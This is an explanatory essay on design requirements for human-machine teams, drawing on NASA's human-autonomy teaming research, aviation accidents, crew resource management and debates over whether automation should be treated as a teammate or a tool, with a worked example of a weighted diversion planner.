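# Design requirements for human-machine teams: two-way communication, transparency and operator-directed override

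## The failures of automation that the requirements are meant to prevent

A human-machine team consists of at least one person and one automated system whose tasks depend on each other and serve a shared goal. Engineers build such teams in aviation, defence, space flight, driving and robotics. Around 2017, researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center set out three main requirements for the machines in these teams: two-way communication with the operator, transparency about what the machine is doing and why, and an interface through which the operator directs the division of work. They called their research programme human-autonomy teaming and started from a list of ways in which ordinary automation goes wrong.

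### A dispatcher with thirty aircraft

An airline dispatcher plans flights from the ground and follows them until they land. In *A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task*, Brandt, Lachter and colleagues describe a simulated ground station where one person follows up to 30 airliners. Nobody can watch that many closely, so software does most of the monitoring. It checks whether each flight is following its clearance and planned path, monitors the weather ahead and the aircraft's systems, and raises a red, amber or green alert according to urgency. When a passenger falls ill or a destination airport closes, the dispatcher uses an automated planner that ranks other places to land. The dispatcher and pilot choose one, the dispatcher sends the route, and the pilot asks air traffic control for approval.

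The dispatcher is the operator here, the person who directs or supervises the machine and is responsible for the result. A machine's level of automation is how much of the task it does without the operator. *What to Automate* (Taylor, 2013) describes this as the division of control between the two. A planner that lists five airports and waits for the dispatcher to choose has a low level. The level would be higher if the planner picked one and sent the route unless the dispatcher objected within a minute, and higher still if it rerouted the flight first and told the dispatcher afterwards.

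Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. For example, a dispatcher might notice that a flight has left its path, realise that the crew is avoiding a storm, and work out that the detour will eat into the fuel reserve. Calibrated trust means relying on the machine to a degree that matches how reliable it is in the case at hand. The dispatcher may be right to rely heavily on a planner for a storm diversion but much less on the same planner for a heart attack, if its data on hospitals are old.

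### A machine in between, or a machine alongside

Shively (2021), in *Human Autonomy Teaming Architecture (Philosophy)*, contrasts two arrangements. In the serial one, the machine is between the operator and the work. In the other, both have access to the work and handle it as a team.

A purely serial planner would take in the weather, the terrain and the condition of the aircraft, and give the dispatcher the name of an airport. The dispatcher could accept or reject it but would have little basis for judging it. A dispatcher who works alongside the planner can read the airport's weather broadcast directly, ask the planner to rate an airport it left out, and supply information the planner lacks, such as the quality of the local emergency medical service.

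The two arrangements overlap more than the diagrams show. With 30 aircraft to follow, even the NASA dispatcher learns of most trouble through software alerts, so monitoring still goes through the machine and only the diversion decision is really shared. A real system will probably mix the two arrangements, so designers should ask which tasks the operator can still do without going through the machine.

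### Four problems

*Developing a General Framework for Human Autonomy Teaming* (Lachter, Brandt and Shively, 2017) starts from four problems: brittleness, opacity, miscalibrated trust, and loss of situation awareness in an operator who is out of the loop. Shively later associated these problems with the serial arrangement in particular.

Brittle automation works well in the situations its designers planned for and fails, often abruptly, outside them. Shively, Lachter and colleagues, in *Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)*, mention self-driving cars that, at the time of writing, still had to contact a remote human when they encountered a person directing traffic. Battiste, Lachter and colleagues, in *Human-Automation Teaming*, distinguish conditions that engineers know the system cannot handle, for which the manual tells the operator to take control, from conditions they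 never foresaw. In both cases the operator is in much the same position, having to take over when the work is most difficult, often with little indication of how the situation developed.

Opacity is an interface failure in which the operator cannot follow what the system is doing or why. Battiste and colleagues describe one of NASA's earlier trials of the planner, in which a participant could not tell whether it prioritized weather, distance or time, and so relied more on personal judgment. The participant had no way to find out whether that was a good decision. Pilots also found the planner's numeric scores misleading, and Lachter and colleagues report that the team replaced them with plain English descriptions.

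Operators can trust a machine too much or too little. They may accept recommendations it is not competent to give, known as misuse, or ignore sound ones, known as disuse. Training people to be more sceptical reduces misuse but makes disuse worse. Operators need a way to tell good recommendations from bad ones, so the NASA group treats miscalibrated trust partly as a consequence of opacity and proposes that the machine display its rationale.

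Better automation can worsen the out-of-the-loop problem, partly because operators who see many correct outputs learn that checking rarely finds an error. In *Situation Awareness and the Future of Automation*, Endsley describes a conundrum in which the more automation a system has, and the more reliable that automation is, the less likely its human overseers are to be aware of critical information and able to take over when needed. She attributes this to weaker vigilance, changes in the information that reaches the operator, and the difference between doing a task and passively watching it.

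*Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of the evidence, found that when drivers using either system turned to other tasks, their situation awareness fell below its level in manual driving. Adaptive cruise control regulates speed and following distance, but the driver still has to attend to the road. High automation lets the driver look away, and a driver who does so loses track of the traffic.

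The four problems do the most damage when they occur together. Suppose the planner has made good recommendations for months, but one evening its weather feed for one airport stops updating, a fault its designers did not plan for. The planner ranks that airport first, and the screen does not show how old the data is. The dispatcher accepts the recommendation because earlier ones were good. Forty minutes later, the pilot reports fog on the runway and asks for another airport. The dispatcher has been working on other flights and no longer knows how much fuel this one has or what the weather is like around it.

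The stale feed started this invented failure, but it need not have led to an emergency. A visible timestamp would have given the dispatcher a reason to check the feed, and a dispatcher who had been monitoring the flight would have had a second airport in mind. Brittleness is hard to remove because designers cannot foresee everything. The other three problems determine how much harm an unforeseen fault does, and designers can do more about them.

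### What the research found before the NASA work

Lisanne Bainbridge, a cognitive psychologist, described how automation affects operators in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". Designers automate most of the work and leave the operator with the tasks they could not automate. The operator then gets little practice in the skills an emergency requires, and has the tiring job of monitoring a system that seldom needs help. Operators need more training than before, even though automation appeared to simplify their job. This problem is hard to solve with small improvements to the machine, because each one makes interventions rarer and gives the operator even less practice.

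Bainbridge offered an argument, and for measurements Lachter and colleagues cite a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey, which pooled 18 experiments. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. The degree combines the level of automation with the stage of the task that the machine takes over (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action or carrying it out). Because few of the original papers reported effect sizes, Onnasch and colleagues ranked the conditions within each experiment, calculated Kendall's tau (a correlation between rankings that runs from −1 to +1) and averaged it across experiments.

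| Measure | Experiments with data | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance when the operator must take over after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload as operators rate it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation was associated with better routine performance and worse recovery from failures. The results for situation awareness and workload are less certain. Four of the eleven experiments found no effect on situation awareness and two found an improvement, while the workload result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

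The sharpest difference appeared where automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action. In the six experiments that compared systems on either side of that boundary, the correlation between degree of automation and routine performance rose to +0.68, and the correlation with performance after a breakdown fell to −0.90. Onnasch and colleagues concluded that where operators' ability to take over matters, they should keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions. NASA's planner already goes beyond analysing information, since a ranked list of airports is advice about what to do. It is therefore important that dispatchers weigh the options themselves, because they have no real part in the choice if they just click on the top entry.

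These numbers are tentative. The −0.90 figure comes from only six experiments, and the ranking method discards the size of each effect. The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments. None of the experiments let participants experience an automation failure during training, which other research has found changes how people behave. More generally, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such data can predict performance in a reasonably complex system, because in their view complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways that emerge only in operation. An airline operations centre may well be such a system. The trade-off is therefore a good reason to test a particular design for problems, but not a reliable way to predict how large those problems will be.

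Onnasch and colleagues also looked at whether better displays of the automation's state reduced the trade-off, and found no evidence that they did. They put little weight on this result because their data had low statistical power for this question. But their analysis, the best-known summary of the problem, does not directly support transparency as the solution.

### Air France 447 and Korean Air 801

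On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. According to the 2012 final report of the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed readings became inconsistent, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode without the normal protection against a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed and then stalled, and the crew had not identified the stall when they hit the water less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

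Battiste and colleagues cite the accident only as an example of the autopilot shutting off in a condition that the engineers had assigned to the human, but it also supports their point about opacity. When the measured speed fell very low, the computers treated the airflow data as invalid and the stall warning stopped. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response, the warning came back. The BEA also noted that the pilots had no training in flying the aircraft by hand at high altitude, which is close to what Bainbridge warned of. Shift Magazine (2021) connects the crash with mode confusion, in which people misjudge what state the automation is in, and reports a warning by the engineering professor Missy Cummings that drivers of partly automated cars may experience it too.

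The accident is weaker evidence for the remedy. The A330 had a conventional autopilot that was not designed to discuss a plan or explain itself, so the crash cannot show that a machine with those abilities would have saved the flight. There was also very little time, and Lachter and colleagues caution that two-way communication may not suit urgent situations. A clear display of the stall and of which protections had been lost might have helped more than any dialogue, though this too is conjecture.

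Korean Air 801 fits the four problems less well. In August 1997 the Boeing 747 struck a hill on a night approach to Guam, and 228 of the 254 people on board died. The radio signal that normally guides aircraft down the correct slope was out of service, so the crew had to descend in steps. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the captain had failed to brief and fly this approach adequately, and that the first officer and flight engineer had failed to monitor and cross-check him effectively. It listed as contributing factors the captain's fatigue, the airline's training, and the Federal Aviation Administration's decision to inhibit a ground-based low-altitude warning system at Guam that had been producing nuisance alarms.

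The accident was mainly a failure of human teamwork. Two crew members could have checked the captain but did not do so effectively in time. Crew resource management, aviation's training in teamwork, is meant to prevent such failures. The accident therefore supports the case for teammates challenging one another openly. The inhibited warning is also a clear example of disuse, because false alarms led an institution to give up a safeguard. But no autopilot handed over a task it could not manage, and the investigation did not test whether a captain would listen to a machine that questioned his plan. The aircraft's own altitude callouts sounded before the impact, and the crew reacted too late.

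### The three requirements

The NASA group's answer to the four problems comes to three requirements:

- Operator and machine should be able to exchange goals, information and reasons in both directions, so that either can supply what the other lacks.
- The machine should make clear what it is doing, why, and what it will do next, in terms the operator already uses.
- The operator should decide how the work is divided between the two, and should be able to change that division during operation.

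Operator-directed override covers more than stopping the machine. Brandt and colleagues describe it as a dynamic allocation of tasks based on operator direction and context, which includes who monitors, who plans, who carries out each step and when the machine must ask first. Shively uses the phrase "Not just hit the red button" for a separate principle, meaningful human control, but it applies here as well. On Air France 447, the automation disconnected and left the pilots to do all the flying at a moment they had not chosen. A stop button could not have handed any of that work back to the automation.

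## The argument from human teamwork and the objections to it

The NASA group modelled its three requirements on the way airline crews work together. The reasoning goes like this:

1. Crews whose members share information and keep command clear make fewer errors.
2. Automation lets its operators down because it lacks the same exchange with them.
3. Designers should therefore build automation that supports this exchange.

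The claim about automation fits opacity, miscalibrated trust and loss of situation awareness. It fits brittleness less well, because an automated planner that cannot handle a closed runway still cannot handle it when it displays the reasons for its plan. The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that what helps two people work together will help a person work with a machine. Most critics dispute that assumption, but the claim about crews also needs checking.

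### What crew resource management asks of pilots

Crew resource management (CRM) uses training and procedures to get crew members to share information and question decisions while one person keeps command. Airlines adopted it after accidents in which someone in the cockpit knew of the danger but the captain did not act on it. In December 1978, a United Airlines DC-8 circled near Portland, Oregon, while its crew dealt with a landing gear problem. The plane ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the captain had not responded properly to the low fuel or to his crew's remarks about it, and that the other two flight crew members had either not fully understood the danger or not successfully communicated their concern. NASA held a workshop on such failures in 1979, and United started a training programme in 1981.

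Under CRM, the captain briefs the plan and asks for corrections. The other pilot monitors, speaks up when something looks wrong, and repeats the warning if the captain ignores it, but the captain still makes the final decision. When one pilot hands the controls to the other, both say so aloud.

Battiste and colleagues derive each NASA requirement from a part of this practice. Good crew members understand what the others are doing and why, so the machine should be transparent. A machine's intentions are usually less obvious than a colleague's, so it has to make its reasoning understandable even where a person might not need to. The requirement for two-way communication comes from having people with different information discuss how to reach a goal. Battiste and colleagues want goals, confidence and reasons stated explicitly, in a shared vocabulary.

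They derive operator direction from the rule that one person is responsible for final decisions. That rule justifies giving the operator the last word, but not letting the operator reassign tasks during the flight. A better precedent for reassignment is the captain's habit of delegating when workload rises, for instance by giving the first officer the controls while the captain works through a checklist.

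There is fairly good evidence that CRM changes how crews behave, but much less that it prevents accidents. In 2001, Salas, Burke and colleagues reviewed 58 published accounts of CRM training. Trainees generally liked the training, learned from it and behaved differently afterwards, but the reviewers could not tell whether it had made flying safer. Airline accidents are too rare for one company to detect a change in its own rate, and the training spread during the same decades as better warning systems.

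Evidence on errors, as opposed to accidents, comes mostly from simulators. In 1981 Foushee and Manos analysed cockpit recordings from a NASA study of Boeing 747 crews and found that crews whose members more often acknowledged each other's remarks made fewer errors. This is only a correlation, and capable crews may both talk more and make fewer errors.

NASA's own crew experiments leave the same gap. In one, ten two-pilot crews handled diversions both side by side and from separate stations. When apart, the pilots became unsure who had control of the aircraft and who was entering an altitude. The researchers then built indicators that showed each person's responsibilities and tested them with 18 crews. With the indicators available, crews spent more time communicating, shared more information relevant to the decision and responded to each other more. Battiste and colleagues think the indicators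 drew attention to the crew's joint responsibility. However, the analysis measured communication, not errors, and both teammates were human.

### A second route to similar requirements

*Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2004) starts from the linguist Herbert Clark's idea of joint activity, meaning any extended set of actions that people carry out in coordination with each other, such as a conversation or driving in traffic. The participants need to be able to predict and direct one another and to maintain common ground, the knowledge and assumptions they share. They also need to enter into what Klein and colleagues call a Basic Compact, a usually unspoken agreement to work together.

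Under the Basic Compact, anyone who is about to drop out must signal it first. A driver rushing someone to hospital may turn on the hazard lights to warn other drivers that the car will no longer behave as they expect. Automation often gives no such signal. It may compensate for ice on one wing without the crew noticing, until it reaches the limit of its authority and the pilots have to take over an aircraft that is already hard to control.

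Common ground takes work even among people with a good shared display. Klein and colleagues watched an army exercise in which a critical event appeared on the shared display. The brigade commander still telephoned a member of his staff because he could not see whether that person had noticed it.

In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) turn these ideas into three properties of a machine. They define dependence as lacking some capacity that a task requires, and interdependence as the set of relationships through which two parties manage such gaps. Their example is a blind person with a guide dog. The dog supplies navigation, but the person now has to control where the dog goes. Similarly, a dispatcher who gives route planning to software then needs to see and steer what the software does.

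Some dependencies are hard, meaning the task cannot proceed without help. Others are soft, meaning help is useful but not necessary, as when one party warns the other that it has started to rain. Johnson and colleagues think good teams differ from great ones mainly in how they handle soft dependencies. To manage either kind, each party has to see, anticipate and influence what the other is doing. Johnson and colleagues call the corresponding properties observability, predictability and directability, and match them to most of the ten challenges.

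| Property | Challenges it covers | Nearest NASA requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Observability: each party can see the other's status and what it knows about the team, task and surroundings | Revealing status and intentions; interpreting signals; managing attention | Transparency, but only from machine to operator |
| Predictability: each party behaves regularly enough for the other to plan around it | The Basic Compact; adequate models of the other participants; mutual predictability | Part of transparency |
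| Directability: each party can influence the other's behaviour and accept influence in turn | Accepting direction; negotiating goals | Operator-directed division of work; two-way communication |
| Outside the three | Collaborative planning, which runs through the whole method; keeping coordination costs down | Two-way communication for planning; nothing for costs |

The biggest mismatch is over predictability. NASA's transparency requirement has the machine show what it will do next, but a machine can do that and still be too erratic to plan around. A machine can also be predictable without explaining anything, as a lift is. Klein and colleagues add that a machine which adapts to its operator may become less predictable, and that operators may then be reluctant to adapt to it. This is a good reason to have the operator change the division of work, as NASA does.

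Observability and directability also apply in both directions in the Johnson scheme, so the machine should detect the operator's state, and a machine's warning counts as directing. NASA, by contrast, gives command to the operator alone. Interdependence doesn't require this, because two parties can depend on each other as equals. The case for giving the operator the final say therefore comes from CRM and from the question of who is responsible for the result.

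NASA's list does not account for the time that each briefing, question and confirmation takes, which could matter a lot to a dispatcher following 30 aircraft. Johnson and colleagues do not address this directly either, but they caution designers against maximizing the three properties and recommend only as much of each as the work needs.

A field study by Stubbs, Hinds and Wettergreen (2007) gives this account some independent support. A science team working with a robot in the desert could not watch it carry out commands, did not always understand its decisions, and had no authority over some of its actions. Johnson and colleagues matched these complaints to their three properties after the fact, so the study shows that the problems are real, but not that the three properties would solve them.

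### Where the analogy is weak

People often work out what a colleague is thinking by imagining themselves in the same position, but Klein and colleagues point out that this does not usually work with machines. They wrote in 2004 that no automation in existence or on the horizon could enter fully into a Basic Compact. They thought future agents might at best join a team the way a young child or a novice does, taking language literally and missing nuance. Language models have since made literal interpretation much less of an obstacle, but software that understands a loosely worded request may still not notice that the operator is too busy to read the answer.

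NASA had a simple version of this problem when the speech system in its ground station talked over the operator and the pilot. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, describe a more systematic test by Demir and colleagues, who gave a software agent one of the three roles in a simulated drone crew. Teams with the agent performed as well as teams of three novices, but worse than teams with an expert in one role. The teams with the agent also volunteered less information, whereas members of good human teams tend to tell colleagues what they need before being asked. The agent was a 2010s model of human cognition, so current software might do better.

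NASA's approach avoids some of this difficulty. In *Application of Human-Autonomy Teaming (HAT) Patterns to Reduced Crew Operations (RCO)*, Shively, Brandt and colleagues rule out "intent inferencing", in which the machine infers what the pilot wants, and have the pilot delegate tasks explicitly. The machine then does not need to understand the pilot as a colleague would, but the pilot has to spend time telling it things that a good first officer would have guessed.

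Accountability is harder to address through design. Shively and colleagues start from a dictionary definition of a team as a group of people who work together, and add "intelligent entities" to it. They also list "shared fate" as a feature of teaming, with a question mark. The question mark is reasonable, because planning software does not share the crew's risk in a crash. A dispatcher doesn't share that risk either, yet US rules make the dispatcher jointly responsible with the captain for planning a domestic airline flight. The more important difference is that an airline can discipline a dispatcher and a regulator can withdraw the dispatcher's certificate. Neither can do anything comparable to software, so responsibility for its advice falls on the people who designed it, bought it or followed it.

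### Teammate or tool

Groom and Nass argued in 2007 that robots lack humanlike mental models and a sense of self, and that people may therefore find them untrustworthy and reject them from teams. They suggested looking for other ways to organize groups of people and robots.

An earlier experiment by Nass and colleagues (1996) weakens the prediction that people will reject machine teammates. Participants who believed that they and a computer depended on each other felt part of a team with it and conformed more to its suggestions, while a shared identity with the computer had no such effect. The greater conformity also shows a danger in the teammate idea, because telling people that they are on a team with a computer does not improve its advice.

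The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman is more concerned with responsibility than with acceptance. In *Human Centered AI* (2021), he rejects the idea that autonomous machines can replace human responsibility. In a book extract published as *Hitting the Books*, he writes that computers are not responsible participants and proposes the word "tele-bots" for devices under human control. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of the debate, describes his view that calling a machine a teammate encourages designers to imitate human sociability and obscures who is responsible, whereas calling it a "supertool" directs them towards predictable results and human control.

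The NASA work does not fit neatly into this contrast, because it uses the word "teammate" but gives the human the final decision. Still, research on blame gives some support to Shneiderman's worry. Lyons and colleagues, who favour the teammate view, list shared accountability among the field's unsolved problems. They cite a survey in which people blamed an autonomous car less than a human driver when both were at fault for an accident. They also report that people blame robots more as the robots become more autonomous. If a machine's apparent independence affects how people assign blame, calling it a colleague might too, although these studies did not test the effect of the word.

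Lyons and colleagues argue for the teammate view from situations where the operator cannot check everything the machine does. Setting an autopilot is much like selecting a floor in a lift, and the pilot can easily verify the result, but a pilot with an autonomous aircraft as wingman has to believe that it will help when needed. They argue that people manage this kind of reliance through social habits that evolved for cooperation, and that machine design should draw on those habits. On their account, such a machine needs agency (the capability and authority to act), the ability to communicate, a way to convey its intent, mental models shared with its human partner, and interdependent work.

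This argument explains why people may want a social basis for trusting a machine, but it does not show that such a basis is reliable. Explaining the reasons for a machine's recommendations may be an alternative. In an experiment that Lyons and colleagues cite, Chien and colleagues showed participants why a planner proposed rerouting a drone. Compliance doubled, and an earlier correlation between trust and compliance disappeared. The participants seem to have followed the reasons instead of relying on a general feeling about the planner, although higher compliance is only an improvement when the planner is right.

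A more basic problem raised in recent work is that researchers use "teammate" for very different arrangements. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) sorted 53 experimental papers into five types of team. In one paper, a person and a facial recognition system control entry to a building, and in another, two people and an AI fly a reconnaissance mission. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026) notes that nearly half of the literature in that review concerns an assistant that acts only after the user does, under a hierarchy of command. The paper still uses the word "teammate", but not to imply personhood. Hughes and Habli doubt that the usual definitions can distinguish a teammate from a tool, and question whether findings from one type of team transfer to another. The same doubt applies to citing these experiments in support of NASA's requirements.

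People can also talk about a machine as a teammate without finding it very useful. In *Out of sync* (2026), students worked for five weeks with one of two AI agents. Students with the "supportive" agent rated it less helpful than students with the "cognitive" agent rated theirs, but they used more words like "teammate" and "peer" in their reflections. The estimated difference in word use was large (1.09 standard deviations) but imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 2.12), and counting words is not a validated way to measure attitudes.

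For military systems, *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) proposes comparing the human to an animal handler instead. A handler is responsible for a working animal that acts on its own and cannot fully explain itself. This comparison suits an opaque system better than the comparison to a colleague, and it makes the handler alone responsible. It is less helpful for the NASA planner, which can list the factors behind its recommendation.

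### What remains without the metaphor

Suppose an airliner with a single pilot is flying from San Francisco to Boston when the automation detects a fuel imbalance. The pilot asks for a diagnosis, learns that the left tank is leaking, and tells a software agent to manage the fuel. A dispatcher on the ground uses another program to plan a diversion and sends the plan to the pilot. The pilot checks and accepts the plan, has the agent clear it with air traffic control, and then tells the agent to carry it out.

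Shively and colleagues use this scenario to illustrate human-autonomy teaming, but they describe the pilot's relationship with the onboard automation as supervisory. They use "cooperate" for the pilot and the dispatcher, who agree on the flight plan, and for the agent's dealings with air traffic control. A human starts every step in the scenario after the first alert.

Supervisory control, in which a person assigns tasks to machines and monitors them, is an older idea than human-autonomy teaming. The supervisor already needs feedback and a means of intervening, so the need for transparency and override does not depend on the team metaphor. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 also showed the need for both. Software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of faulty sensor data, and Boeing had not described this function in the pilots' manuals. *AI Designed With Humans in Mind*, a review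 of Shneiderman's book in Issues in Science and Technology, concludes from the crashes that operators must know how such systems work and how to take over, and that someone must be responsible when the systems fail.

Shneiderman's guidelines overlap with NASA's requirements. According to The Next Web (2022), they include previews of what the machine is about to do, which help make it predictable. They also include audit trails and failure reviews, which help investigators establish responsibility but are not among NASA's three requirements. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) argues that designers can combine high automation with high human control. A phone camera, for example, sets focus and exposure automatically while the photographer still chooses the picture. This fits NASA's idea that an operator can delegate a great deal and remain in charge.

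Dropping the team metaphor affects the requirement for two-way communication most. A tool can accept settings, answer questions and raise an alarm, but it sounds odd to negotiate with one about goals. The better justification for two-way communication, which does not depend on the metaphor, is that the operator and the machine often have different information and neither can choose well alone. For example, the planner has the fuel figures and the dispatcher knows the local hospitals. Where the operator already has all the relevant information, there is little reason to build more than a command and a confirmation.

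The choice of metaphor matters more for features outside NASA's list. Lyons and colleagues report that a simulated robot wingman whose messages emphasized good intentions reduced student participants' workload and improved their view of the collaboration. Someone designing a tool would probably leave such messages out. There is a case for doing so, because the messages may increase trust without helping the pilot judge whether the wingman is right.

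The agency that Lyons and colleagues require could also conflict with operator control. They cite a survey in which most respondents thought autonomous robots should be able to refuse orders that violate rules of engagement. The operator of such a robot would not have the final decision on those orders, so the designers would have to decide in advance which orders it may refuse and who is responsible if it refuses wrongly.

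## Two-way communication about goals, constraints and options

The information that an operator and a machine need to exchange varies with the job, but NASA researchers compared airline dispatch, photography and car navigation and found that the same kinds of information recurred. With a NATO working group, they began to write this up as a design pattern, a reusable solution to a common problem. The pattern divides the information into authority, context and options.

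### What each side has to supply

Authority is about who may do what. In the simplest case, the operator and the machine only need to know which of them is currently doing a task. Authority can also be conditional, as when a driver lets the navigation system switch to side streets only if that saves more than ten minutes.

Context includes the goal, the constraints that rule some solutions out, and the priorities for choosing among the rest. Options are the possible courses of action. The machine should give its reasons for each one, the consequences it expects and its confidence in them. In the dispatch example, information would pass in both directions under every heading:

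| Content | From operator to machine | From machine to operator |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Which steps the machine may take alone and when it must ask | Which steps it is taking now, and under which rule |
| Goal | What the diversion is meant to achieve | A warning that the goal is out of reach, or a proposal to change it |
| Constraints | Facts missing from its data, such as a hospital that has stopped admitting patients | Limits the operator may have missed, such as fuel range |
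| Priorities | How much extra flying time better medical care is worth | The weights it is currently using |
| Options | Other airports for the machine to evaluate | Ranked airports with reasons, expected consequences and confidence |

The machine needs to know the goal as well as the plan, because a plan can stop serving its goal. Armies deal with this through "commander's intent", a statement of what the commander wants to achieve, which lets subordinates drop the plan if they find a better one. *Issues in Human‒Agent Communication* (Barnes, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2019), a US Army report, applies the idea to software. In its example, a planning agent sends a ground robot to watch a bridge, but the robot falls behind schedule and the surveillance becomes more urgent. The operator can tell the agent that timeliness now matters more and let it work out a new plan, or suggest sending a drone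 and have the agent assess the consequences.

A good interface should let operators both change the machine's priorities and propose solutions directly. Operators who know what matters but not how to achieve it will prefer to change the priorities, but those who already have a solution in mind would find it tedious to adjust priorities until the machine produced the same solution.

### Cheyenne or Denver

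NASA developed its diversion planner, the Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner, from its earlier tool for finding emergency landing sites for damaged aircraft. It rates nearby airports on risk, fuel, weather, terrain, distance and facilities, and combines the ratings into an overall score. Battiste and colleagues report that the team later added sliders that set how much each factor counts.

In an example from Brandt and colleagues, an aircraft has to divert for a medical emergency. The dispatcher selects a prepared plan for such cases, which raises the planner's starting weights for medical facilities and arrival time. The planner recommends Cheyenne, which has a trauma centre three nautical miles from the airport. Denver is closer to the aircraft, but its trauma centre is further from the runway.

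A simplified version with invented numbers shows what the weights do. Suppose the planner considers only medical care and arrival time and scores each from 0 to 1, where higher is better. Cheyenne gets 0.9 for medical care and 0.6 for arrival time, while Denver gets 0.6 and 0.8. If *w* is the weight on medical care and the rest goes to arrival time, the totals are:

- Cheyenne: 0.9*w* + 0.6(1 − *w*) = 0.6 + 0.3*w*
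- Denver: 0.6*w* + 0.8(1 − *w*) = 0.8 − 0.2*w*

| Weight on medical care | Cheyenne | Denver | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.78 | 0.68 | Cheyenne |
| 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.72 | Tie |
| 0.3 | 0.69 | 0.74 | Denver |

The ranking changes when the weight on medical care reaches 0.4, so the dispatcher only has to decide whether that weight should be above 0.4. Battiste and colleagues call this "what if exploration", in which the operator moves a slider and sees whether the recommendation changes. If Cheyenne ranks first at every weight the dispatcher considers reasonable, the dispatcher and the system don't need to discuss the weight further.

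Weights convey priorities, but they are a poor way to convey facts. Suppose the dispatcher learns that Cheyenne's trauma centre is overloaded. With a medical weight of 0.6, Denver should rank first once Cheyenne's medical score falls below about 0.73. If the dispatcher cannot correct that score, they can only move Denver to the top by lowering the medical weight below 0.4. The planner then gives the right answer, but with too little weight on medical care, which would distort its ranking if the dispatcher had to look for a third airport.

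Constraints also need to be handled separately. In a weighted sum, a high score on one factor can make up for a low score on another, so a closed airport next to an excellent hospital might still rank well. The planner has to remove closed airports before it scores the rest, and the dispatcher needs a way to report a closure that is missing from the planner's data.

Even a correct weight can be hard to interpret. A weight of 0.6 on arrival time means little unless the operator knows whether the difference between a good and a bad score is five minutes or an hour. When the NASA team later put the planner on a simulated flight deck, pilots asked for better labels on the sliders. It may also help to ask about the goal more directly. In a medical emergency, the dispatcher mostly wants to minimize the time until the patient gets suitable treatment, including the flight and the ambulance ride.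 If the planner estimated this total, the dispatcher would have fewer trade-offs to make.

### Channel, language, timing and symmetry

An exchange of this kind needs a working channel, a shared language and suitable timing, and each side must be able to start it.

No channel is best for everything. Models of airline crews handling air traffic control clearances suggest that crews receive a spoken clearance faster than a text one, unless they write it down. Writing down a spoken clearance takes considerably longer than printing a text one, so text suits complicated clearances better. In NASA's ground station, operators could select aircraft and start the planner by voice, but speech recognition worked for only some participants. When the six participants rated whether they preferred voice to the mouse on a scale from 1 to 9, their answers averaged 4.17 and varied widely (standard deviation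 3.13). They slightly agreed that voice would be more useful if it worked, so they would probably have liked it better if it had.

A shared language means the operator and machine attach the same meaning to the same words. Barnes and colleagues give the example of telling a robot to put a glass of water down. A person would look for a table, while a robot that takes the words literally might put the glass on the floor. One solution is to restrict the vocabulary, which they think is more efficient for simple commands. For more complex work they discuss Controlled English, which combines a specialized vocabulary with AI techniques for one field. After a military intelligence officer trained one such system by working with it, it could help a human partner analyse intelligence in a laboratory. Barnes and colleagues warn that such systems may fail when something new enters the situation.

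Information has to arrive early enough to use and when the recipient can take it in. Operator and machine may also work at very different speeds. In *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming*, a survey of research on large groups of cooperating robots, Hussein, Ghignone and colleagues (2018) note that a swarm normally makes decisions orders of magnitude faster than a person. An operator could not approve each of those decisions, and so has to communicate goals and limits instead.

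Symmetry means that either side can start an exchange, ask a question, propose a plan or point out a problem, even though they do not have equal authority. Barnes and colleagues call the human the "senior partner", who can change the agent's priorities or replace its plan. Holder, Huang and colleagues argue in *Designing for Bi-Directional Transparency in Human-AI-Robot-Teaming* that people and machines work together better when each understands the other's capabilities, limits and context. For example, if a planning agent has no data showing that the dispatcher is handling another emergency, it may send a sensible question at a bad time.

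### Checking what the machine has understood

Even with a good channel and a shared vocabulary, the machine can misunderstand a command. Air traffic control has a routine for this problem between people. The pilot reads an instruction back, and the controller listens for errors. The equivalent with a machine has four steps:

1. The operator gives a command.
2. The machine translates it into something it can carry out.
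3. The machine displays its translation before acting on it.
4. The operator confirms or corrects it.

The Cockpit Control Language, which the avionics company Honeywell developed around 2000, is an early example. To program a conventional flight management system, a pilot has to translate the controller's instruction into the computer's own sequence of pages and modes. *Developing a Pilot-Centered Autoflight Interface* (Riley, 2000) proposed basing the interaction on what pilots already know about flying. Pilots would enter an instruction much as they received it, as an action and a target, such as "descend" and an altitude.

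Norris reported in Flight International that Honeywell pointed to the navigation display as a check on the pilot's input. If a pilot over Mexico enters a waypoint that turns out to be in Alaska, the route on the map makes the mistake obvious, and the pilot can go back through the entries to find it. At the time, Honeywell still described the language as "just a concept". By 2002, Riley, DeMers and colleagues had a working development platform with a parser that accepted a limited form of natural language, as they describe in *The Cockpit Control Language Program*.

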